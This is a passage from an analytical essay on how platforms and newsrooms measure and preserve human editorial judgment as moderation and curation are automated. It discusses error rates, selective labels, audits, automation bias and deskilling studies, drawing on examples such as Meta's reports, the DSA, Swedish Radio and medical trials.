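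The full model beat the stated criteria in most fields, especially peer review. When the two gave different predictions about which papers a conference had accepted, the full model was right about twice as often. The researchers do not claim that the difference is tacit knowledge, since they reached that explanation by ruling out others. But the gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment, as one would expect if some of it were what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

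### Have language models answered Polanyi?

Polanyi's paradox is out of date as an argument that machines can't acquire unstated skills. The problem Polanyi described affects anyone who has to state a rule, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need a stated rule. Apprentices have always learned in roughly this way. Language models write English fluently, even though nobody has ever written down the full rules for using it.

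Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, goes further and argues that these models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns how a system's internal structure produces whole patterns of behaviour, while Collins is concerned with taking part in a society, so Budding and Collins could both be right.

Taking part in a field's discussions might matter because experts' decisions to ignore a paper usually leave no published trace. Collins and Thorne's *Large language models and scientific discourse* draws on a 2014 study in which physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. Anyone searching the literature can find such a paper, but a model that learns from published text may have little evidence that experts dismissed it. A company could reduce this problem by recording its editors'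 discussions, so it is partly a shortage of data and not a permanent limit on machines.

A model that learns from past decisions may also misjudge a case without a precedent. Suppose a model had learned from 10,000 photographs the Associated Press handled before June 1972, and the agency had rejected every one with frontal nudity. The model would have rejected the napalm photograph too, missing the exception that Horst Faas and Hal Buell made. If that were its only error, its accuracy would still have been 99.99 percent. People also tend to repeat what they usually do, and an editor in Saigon rejected the picture at first.

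A modern language model can use more than a list of past decisions. It can process an argument about what a rule is for, and it might well recommend publishing the photograph if asked to weigh its news value against the girl's privacy. It can also apply a policy written this morning to an event from this afternoon, so Neumann and colleagues overstate their case when they write that AI can only look backward. The 2026 study also found that the texts its full model rated much higher than the stated criteria did were often novel or surprising. But favoring surprising articles doesn't show that a model can decide what to do when a rule and its purpose conflict.

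None of these tests measures that ability, because each scores a model against labels or choices that people had already made. Hart's unclear cases have no settled answer to match. A model can propose an answer and give reasons for it, and its answer may be better than the editor's. The publisher still has to decide whether to adopt it, because that decision also determines what the rule is for.

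A single new decision also settles little by itself. When Facebook restored the napalm photograph, it could have been setting a precedent for famous pictures, for news photographs, for evidence of atrocities, or for posts that a prime minister defends. Most of those readings would also have protected the concentration camp photograph that Facebook deleted two years later, but no one could tell from the example alone which reading to follow.

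## How would one measure what a human reviewer adds?

To measure what its reviewers add, a platform has to compare results with and without them, and someone has to judge which results were right. Experienced reviewers are usually best able to do that, so the measurement is much easier to make before they leave. The error rates that platforms publish are a poor substitute, because most of them combine the work of people and software, and a few very serious errors hardly change them.

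### Who decides the right answer?

Testers score a human or machine reviewer against a reference standard, the set of decisions they treat as correct. Meta uses the decisions of its most experienced reviewers. This is sensible, but a model tested this way can't appear better than those reviewers, even if it is.

Suppose the experienced reviewers judge 95 percent of posts correctly, a new model judges 97 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A post either breaks the rules or doesn't, so the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 92.3 percent of posts. If the reviewers' decisions are used as the correct answers, the model scores 92.3 percent and the reviewers score 100 percent by definition. The model could reach 100 percent only by repeating every mistake the reviewers made.

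The same test can show that a model is better than ordinary reviewers if the testers score both against experienced reviewers. To learn whether the model is also better than the experienced reviewers, someone has to recheck the posts on which they disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the model. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar process for the samples used to measure mistakes, in which two people may label an item and a third decides if they differ. This corrects careless mistakes but not a misunderstanding that all three share. Even unanimous committees at NeurIPS sometimes contradicted each other.

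Meta says that AI reduced users' reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80 percent. These reports are a useful check that doesn't rely on reviewers, though users can't report an impersonator who has fooled them.

A reference standard also goes out of date as slang and policies change, so experts have to keep labelling new posts. If they leave, the company can go on testing its software against their old decisions, and the score may stay high while the software gets worse at judging current posts. Meta says it plans to strengthen its specialist team, which would help. The experts also need to label posts before they see the software's answers. Otherwise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, will shift their labels towards the answers they are supposed to test.

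### Outcomes that nobody sees

Another way to score a decision is by its outcome, but a gatekeeper's decision often determines whether anyone can observe that outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the loan officers had approved an application that the software would have refused, but when the officers had refused one that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

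The problem is milder for moderators than for judges or lenders, because a platform can keep a copy of a deleted post and ask somebody else whether it broke the rules. But nobody can observe what effect the post would have had if it had stayed up, such as how far a rumour would have spread. The same was true of the stories that Mr. Gates rejected.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient moderator leaves up 98 of every 100 flagged posts and a strict one leaves up 90, and both review a similar mix of posts. Testers take the lenient moderator's 98 and have the software remove the eight it rates as worst. They can then compare the harm done by the remaining 90 with that done by the strict moderator's 90, because all of those posts were left up. The method can't be used once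 a single model with a single threshold makes all the decisions, because there is no lenient moderator to start from.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person can leave on a signature or must deposit cash. At randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a formula's recommendation, based mostly on the person's age and criminal history. The judge always made the final decision.

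The judge's decisions differed from the formula's recommendation at 30 percent of hearings when the judge did not have it, and at about 25 percent when the judge did. The advice had some influence, but it did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the formula automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, at least for predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, because the formula too often recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge, though a result from 2024 is weak evidence about today's models.

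The experiment measured the effect of the advice directly, but it could only put limits on how software would do alone. D’Amour explains why, using the simple case of one group of human decisions. The uncertain cases are those that the person refused and the software would have accepted. The possible difference in performance then covers a range whose width is

(1 + *ℓ*) × Pr(person refuses, software accepts)

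where *ℓ* is the cost of a wrong refusal compared with a wrong acceptance. In Dane County, 9.4 percent of the hearings without advice were of this kind. If both errors cost the same, that group alone would leave a range of almost 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by also using the hearings with advice.

Researchers can narrow the range to a single figure by making stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires, roughly, that the records include everything relevant that the person used, and that every kind of case has some chance of being accepted. A moderator who relies on unrecorded knowledge of local politics breaks the first condition. Past decisions are therefore least informative about a reviewer's contribution when it depends on information missing from the records.

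### Meta's two error rates

Meta has explained its measurements in unusual detail for a large platform. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means about nine of every hundred items Facebook removed should have stayed up. Meta also reported that in late 2025 its wrongful removals made up less than 0.1 percent of all content.

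These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for the same three months. Meta removed less than 1 percent of everything people posted, and about one removal in ten was a mistake. Out of 100,000 posts, that is at most 1,000 removals and roughly 100 mistakes, which is 10 percent of the removals but 0.1 percent of the posts.

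The first percentage is more useful to someone whose post has just been removed. The second is closer to the risk that someone's next post will be removed by mistake, and it is low mainly because Meta removes so little. If Meta removed 0.9 percent of posts and was wrong about half of those removals, it would wrongly remove only 0.45 percent of all posts. But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and even 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million.

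Neither percentage includes missed violations, so a company can improve both by removing only the most obvious cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent since the company began trying to remove less. Fewer removals alone could explain some of that fall.

Precision for a whole platform also depends mostly on its most common kind of removal. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92 percent precision and 8 million violent posts with only 60 percent precision, its overall precision would still be 91 percent. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that precision was much lower for violent posts.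 When Meta counts wrongful removals, it avoids this problem by measuring precision separately for each kind of content and then adding up the results.

The biggest drawback of using Meta's precision figure to measure what reviewers add is that it combines removals by software and by people. A rise from 90 to 91 percent could mean that the software improved, that the reviewers improved, or that the more accurate of the two handled a larger share of removals.

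### When measured prevalence changes

Prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, counts missed violations. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that the company samples views and has people label the content shown. The result therefore depends on how those people apply the rules.

The measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose in 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed the rise to better training for the people labelling the samples, not to an increase in such content. Several measures also rose on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, largely because of changes to training and to how reviewers worked. According to Meta, those changes also explained an apparent rise in nudity and sexual activity on Instagram in the following quarter, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent.

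Meta deserves credit for disclosing this. It also means that earlier labellers had been missing violations, so the older, lower figures were too flattering.

In March 2026 Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The models may well have done so, but the fall was about 0.03 percentage points, and a change in training had just moved the corresponding Instagram figure by a similar amount. Meta's summary of the results does not separate the effect of better removal from any effect of the new measurement method.

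*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that has produced daily estimates of this prevalence for more than a year. A language model labels the sampled posts at about 5 percent of the cost of human labelling, and people check a random part of each day's sample. On a separate test set labelled by policy experts, the model's accuracy was within about 3 percent of human reviewers'.

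That is good enough for many purposes, but rare violations make prevalence very sensitive to small labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

*θ* = (*θ*<sub>L</sub> − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *θ* is the true prevalence of violations and *θ*<sub>L</sub> is the prevalence according to the model's labels. The model correctly flags a share *r* of the violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the non-violating items.

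Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, and the model recognises 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent items. The measured prevalence will be about 0.195 percent, nearly twice the true figure. If an update halves the model's false alarms, the measured prevalence will drop to about 0.145 percent. That looks like a 25 percent improvement in safety, although the true prevalence has not changed.

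The correction would remove this error if Pinterest knew *f* precisely. But measuring a rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.02 percentage points takes nearly 100,000 innocent items that people have labelled correctly. Dobi and colleagues prefer to leave the main figure uncorrected and watch *r* and *f* for changes, which is practical but requires experts to keep labelling.

The reliability of the measurement also depends on whether the model that labels posts is separate from the models that remove them. Pinterest's labelling model is separate, and its enforcement models only help decide which posts to sample for measurement. If one model did both jobs, any violation it didn't recognise would stay on the platform and be missing from the measured prevalence. A model from another company may still miss some of the same violations, so human checks remain useful.

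### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation, which the European Commission says include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The first reports in a common format covered the second half of 2025 and were due in February 2026. The Commission expects the format to make platforms easier to compare (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

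*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight large platforms. Five appear below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' videos and posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

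Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, as its recall shows, yet its accuracy rounds to 100 percent. This is possible if fewer than about one post in a hundred breaks the rules, because the software is then right about the many posts that don't break them. In that case, a program that never removed anything would be about 99 percent accurate on the same posts.

YouTube's recall is hard to believe. Taken literally, it means the software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations, although in 2020 software had first detected 95 percent of the videos the company removed. The three YouTube figures are consistent with each other if about 1.1 percent of the items broke the rules and the software caught almost none of them. YouTube may have counted only violations that software removed without human involvement, but Trujillo and colleagues found no such explanation. For advertisements,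 YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent.

The Act calls for these figures by language, which would help show whether software does worse outside English. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X reported them by language, and X covered seven of the 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

Platforms have to send a record of each decision to a public database, but these records don't reliably show whether a person made the decision. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, even though it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated.

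Even full compliance would provide only half of the comparison, because this duty covers the errors of automated systems but not those of human reviewers. Meta's other figures don't reliably supply the missing half. Facebook reported 96 percent precision for its software in the EU and a little over 90 percent for software and people together worldwide. These figures cover different countries and different samples, which could explain the whole difference, so one can't conclude from them that people made most of the mistakes.

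### Five very costly errors

Even an accurate and honestly reported error rate may not be enough to measure what a human reviewer adds. Suppose human reviewers make 300 errors per 100,000 posts and software makes 240. The software makes 20 percent fewer errors, so it will score better on any test that counts them.

Suppose human reviewers make 300 errors and the software makes 240, and we weight each error by the harm it does. All of the reviewers' errors are ordinary ones, such as removing a harmless joke, and each has a weight of 1. The software makes 235 ordinary errors and five grave ones, such as leaving up a credible threat that somebody later carries out. Each grave error has a weight of 100. The weighted total is 300 for the reviewers and 235 + 500, or 735, for the software.

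The weight of 100 for a grave error is arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The software does worse whenever a grave error is more than 13 times as harmful as an ordinary one. At a weight of 100, even one grave error among the 240 would make the software more harmful than the people. The example assumes that people make no grave errors, which would also need testing with real reviewers.

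A company might hope to find the problem by checking a random sample of the software's decisions. If five posts in 100,000 involve a grave error, the chance that a sample of 2,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. Nine times out of ten, the auditors would find nothing grave. They could then say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 150 in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. Meta has the same difficulty with violations that people rarely view, and publishes an upper limit for them instead of an estimate.

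The auditors would need about 60,000 posts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one grave error. At 100 posts an hour, that is 600 hours, or roughly four months' work for one person. A large platform could easily afford this for one language and one kind of content, but it would have to repeat the work for every combination it cared about, and again after major updates. Finding one error would also give only a rough estimate of how often grave errors occur. Even for ordinary errors, separate random samples would need well over 100,000 posts each to reliably distinguish 240 errors from 300.

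Auditors can review fewer posts by sampling more of those that a risk score marks as suspicious, then weighting the results to correct for this. At Pinterest, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. A tenfold gain would cut the 60,000 posts to 6,000. But a grave error may happen because the software classifies a dangerous post as harmless. If the risk score is wrong in the same way, this method will be less likely than random sampling to select that post.

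### Five ways to measure a reviewer's contribution

A company has several methods available, and each misses different things.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running: people and software judge the same posts, but only one decision takes effect | Where they disagree | Errors that both make |
| Random audit: experts check a random sample of decisions | The rate of common errors | Most rare errors, and any the experts don't recognise |
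| Appeals: users challenge decisions | Some wrongful removals | Mistakes nobody appeals, and most missed violations |
| Planted test cases: testers add posts whose right answer they know | How reviewers or software handle a particular danger | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Random withdrawal: software decides a random share of posts without a reviewer | The difference reviewers make to what happens afterwards | Slow effects, and help that reviewers give to the whole system |

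Running the software in parallel with the reviewers is the easiest way to find the five grave errors. In the example, people and software would disagree on at most 540 of the 100,000 posts. Since the people made no grave errors, all five of the software's would be among those 540, which an expert could read in a day or so. After the reviewers had left, an auditor would have to read far more posts to be fairly sure of finding even one. The reviewers need to decide without seeing the software's answer, and they may take less care if they know their decisions won't count.

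Measuring how often appeals succeed requires no sampling, but the people who appeal are a selected group, so their success rate can't be applied to all removals. This was true of YouTube's appeals in 2020, and it is true of disputes settled by independent bodies under the European law. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. Appeals also tend to disappear when reviewers do, as happened when Meta was short of staff in 2020.

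Planted cases are the best way to test for a danger that is rare but known. If software handles 300 varied examples correctly, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of similar posts. A random audit might never include 300 such posts. But the result applies only to posts that resemble the planted ones, and few testers would have thought to plant a poll about a woman's death beside the report of it.

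Withdrawing human review at random comes closest to a direct measure of what reviewers add. The company would keep its rules and thresholds the same, let software decide alone on a random 5 percent of posts, and compare complaints, corrections and later expert judgments with those for the other 95 percent. At Facebook in 2016 and YouTube in 2020, instructions or thresholds changed along with the staff, which makes the effects hard to separate. Random withdrawal would avoid that problem. It could also capture the effect of knowledge that reviewers use but don't record, as long as that knowledge affects what happens to individual posts.

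The drawback is that this method would cause some real harm. In the example, the company would expect to cause five grave errors for every 100,000 posts it left to software. That would be hard to defend for posts about threats or suicide, though a company could reduce the harm by having a person check them an hour later. For spam or misplaced advertisements, the risk is small. Where withdrawing human review is too dangerous, Ben-Michael and colleagues' design is a good alternative, because a person still makes every decision and only the showing of the software's advice is randomized.

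Withdrawing human review from some posts can still underestimate what reviewers add. Suppose a moderator notices a new code word for drugs and tells the policy team, who update the software. The update improves decisions on all posts, including the 5 percent that no moderator sees. The difference between the two groups will therefore be smaller than the effect of removing moderators altogether. A company could test for this by withdrawing reviewers from a whole language or region for several months, but it would have fewer groups to compare, and everyone in the unreviewed groups would bear the risk.

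## Can the judgment be kept while the work is automated?

A company can automate most editorial work and still keep some of the judgment behind it, but having a person approve the software's decisions may preserve very little. People tend to accept what software suggests, and they may lose skill if they rarely decide anything themselves. A company is more likely to keep their judgment if they record it before the software acts, or if they see cases the software did not select. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where a later test can often show who was right.

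### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias affects trained professionals even when they are free to ignore the machine. In a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

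*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, so if they did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but that hardly matters here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

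No group in the trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. A smaller study of breast screening avoids this problem because its ten readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The test contained many more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the fall in ordinary screening could be much smaller.

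Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes another experiment, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. People also defer to each other. The same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. A junior editor who trusts a senior one can also accept a wrong judgment.

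### Harder work and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person left in charge of an automated system may be badly placed to help. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operators then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though they have had less practice than before.

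Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had learned to run them by hand, but later generations of operators would not have that experience. Operators also need to know what has been happening in the process. Some who ran plants manually came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called in suddenly has no time to do this.

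Moderators could lose both kinds of knowledge. A moderator who judges every reported post sees hundreds of ordinary jokes and insults, and learns how a group of users normally talks. If software handles the ordinary posts, the moderator sees only the disputed ones and has less to compare them with. The parallel with plant operators is not exact, because a moderator can often wait and ask someone about a doubtful post, while an operator may have only seconds.

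Having someone watch the software doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching for something that rarely happens. Better software makes this harder. If the software makes one mistake in every ten decisions, someone who checks 100 decisions an hour will see a mistake every six minutes on average. If it makes one in 10,000, the average wait is 100 working hours. Requiring the checker to keep a log may not help either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

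### Do people lose skill after working with AI?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, lost skill after working with AI. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

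The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

The study has several weaknesses, many of which its authors acknowledge. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their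 habits.

Two of the study's own results are also reasons for caution. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the earlier rate of 28.4 percent. The difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. And much of the drop in the detection rate without AI came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. A group with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a rate closer to average in the next, whether or not AI was introduced in between.

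According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a longer study by Okumura and others found no such drop in unaided detection, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. The researchers followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Some caution is warranted here too, because the team included developers of the AI system.

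Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest that doctors who practise one part of a task less may be giving more attention to other parts. That is harmless as long as someone can still do the neglected part when the AI fails. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. The question would be even harder to settle in the case of editors, because no test can confirm that a story belonged on the front page the way a laboratory can confirm an adenoma.

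### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Many governments rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some forbid decisions by software alone, some let officials depart from the software's advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight required by policies on human review of an agency's algorithms. In Green's view, the policies then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

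The same criticism applies to platforms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. But people can still improve decisions. In the Dane County bail experiment, following the formula automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The evidence Green demands could show which arrangements work.

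### Scores set by editors

Editors can give the software their judgment in advance. At Sweden's public radio broadcaster, an editor rates each news story before publication, as Zachrison (2020) explains in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*. The ratings cover how big the story is, how long it will stay relevant, and how far it meets public service values, for example by including the voices of people affected. Software turns the ratings into a score that determines the story's position and starts to fall as soon as the story is published. A strong story might start with 25 points and lead the page, but a new story of average importance would overtake it a couple of hours later.

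The broadcaster's 26 local newsrooms began to rely on this system in September 2020. Before that, a digital editor had moved stories up and down by hand all day. The system automates that work and leaves the rating to journalists who know the area. It has also put some unwritten criteria into writing. According to Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*, one item on the checklist is whether Swedish Radio is the first to report a story. Schultz had to infer this exclusivity criterion from watching Danish newsrooms.

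Swedish Radio analysed 32,600 stories and found that those rated highly for both news value and public service values had 30 to 40 percent more listeners, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). A high score also gives a story a better position, which attracts listeners, so the finding doesn't show that the editors had picked what listeners wanted.

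The method fails if editors don't use the whole scale. Zachrison admitted in 2020 that most stories were being rated "standard". When nearly every story has the same rating, their order depends mostly on how new they are. A score for each story also can't reflect what else is on the page, which Galtung and Ruge thought affected an item's value. If five stories about one flood all deserve a high score, they will all go to the top unless another rule or an editor prevents it.

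Ratings can also change the work they measure. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio from 2018 to 2023, concludes that the rating categories affected the organisation more than the sorting did. Reporters left their desks more often and made recordings with a stronger sense of place, which the categories rewarded. Managers could also use the data to audit journalists' work continuously. Zachrison counts the extra reporting outside the office as a success, and it may well be one. But journalists who know that managers are watching the ratings have a reason to produce what scores well, and the work may then be rated less honestly.

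The New York Times gives its software more freedom. According to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), written by one of the newspaper's data scientists, algorithms help fill nearly half of its home page. Editors choose the pool of eligible stories or set the rules for it. The software then learns which stories attract clicks and adjusts its choices to each reader. It also factors in a measure of importance, such as a rank that editors give each story.

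Editors can also pin a story to the top, where it stays until they unpin it, and guarantee every story a minimum number of appearances before the software takes over. After the newspaper automated its features section in spring 2024, editors had to update that section a third less often, and readers' engagement rose. That agrees with the German homepage experiment, in which the best combination of editor and algorithm did better than either alone.

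Guaranteeing important stories a higher minimum number of appearances usually reduces engagement, so the newsroom and the data team use experiments to set the minimum together. The experiments measure the lost clicks precisely, but nothing measures what readers gain from seeing an important story, so the minimum could shrink over time without anyone deciding that importance matters less.

Another weakness is that the newspaper sometimes infers a story's importance from how long it spent in a prominent position. That works if editors chose the position, but if software chose it, the system learns from its own earlier decisions. Editors had trouble seeing those decisions at first because the page hid stories they had already read, including their own. The newspaper had to build a browser tool to show them what the algorithm was doing.

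### Sending uncertain cases to people

A platform can let software decide the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This saves a lot of work, but reviewers can't correct the software's mistakes on posts they never see. Suppose the software estimates the chance that each of 100,000 posts breaks the rules, and its estimates are right on average.

| Estimated chance of a violation | Posts | Actual violations | What happens |
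|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 950 | Software leaves the post up |
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 | A person decides |
| 98% | 1,000 | 980 | Software removes the post |

People look at only 4 percent of the posts and deal with about half of the violations. But 950 violations, nearly a quarter of the total, stay up without anyone looking at them. This happens even though the software's confidence is justified, because the top row contains so many posts that even 1 percent of them is a large number.

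The results are worse when the software is confident but wrong. Suppose another 300 of the posts in the top row use a new code word for drugs. The software has processed the word only in its innocent sense, so it gives each post a 1 percent chance of breaking the rules. The same lack of examples makes it both wrong and confident, so none of these posts reaches a person. Sending people every post with an estimated chance above 20 percent, or even above 5 percent, would not catch them.

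Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening shows that a related method can work. Software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists, who read the high-risk mammograms twice and the rest once. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read everything, and cut the reading work by 44 percent, according to Sánchez. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas a platform that uses routing to save staff leaves most posts unread by people.

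One way to catch confident errors is to check the advice with other models. In a 2026 trial, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. These physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed.

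A second opinion of this kind helps only if the other models don't make the same mistake. In the Zefr test, every model mislabelled the Japanese video about caffeine addiction, so a traffic light based on those models would probably have been green.

### Random audits

A random audit can catch confident errors because it selects decisions for experts to review regardless of how confident the software was. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 posts that the software left up would contain about three with the new code word, with a 96 percent chance of at least one. An auditor would still have to recognise the word, and catching rarer errors would require far larger samples.

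Pinterest already has people check a random sample of its model's labels every day. The value of checking many cases together is clearest in medicine. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts. They reviewed every stay, but an audit of a much smaller random sample could have revealed errors this common. Individual doctors saw one alert at a time and could not tell how the program was doing overall.

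Audits improve nothing if the company ignores the results. They also depend on people who can still judge cases for themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately measuring doctors' performance with and without AI, which would show whether that ability is fading. Sánchez also proposes audits of unaided skill, but only as an idea that needs testing.

### A veto that the software can't undo

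An editor's veto is useful only if the software can't override it. Microsoft warned MSN's staff that its software might republish an article they had deleted, so they couldn't be sure a deletion would last. A better system would record the deletion and block every copy of the article until a person lifted the block. The New York Times gives editors the opposite power, letting them pin stories that the algorithm can't move.

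Even a binding veto fails if using it takes too much effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked figures that AI had taken from tables of emissions data. When they also had to supply the right figure for anything they marked as wrong, they left more errors in place, though they also changed fewer figures that were already right. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics wrongly changed more correct figures.

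Moderators would probably feel the same pressure. At 100 posts an hour, a moderator has 36 seconds for each. If every refusal requires two minutes of explanation, each one takes the time needed for more than three other posts. Fear of blame can add to the pressure. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that an expert who overrules AI and is wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may look safer.

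Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. A company could ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the software's answer. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

People can also use a veto badly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control. A company should therefore audit refusals as well as approvals.

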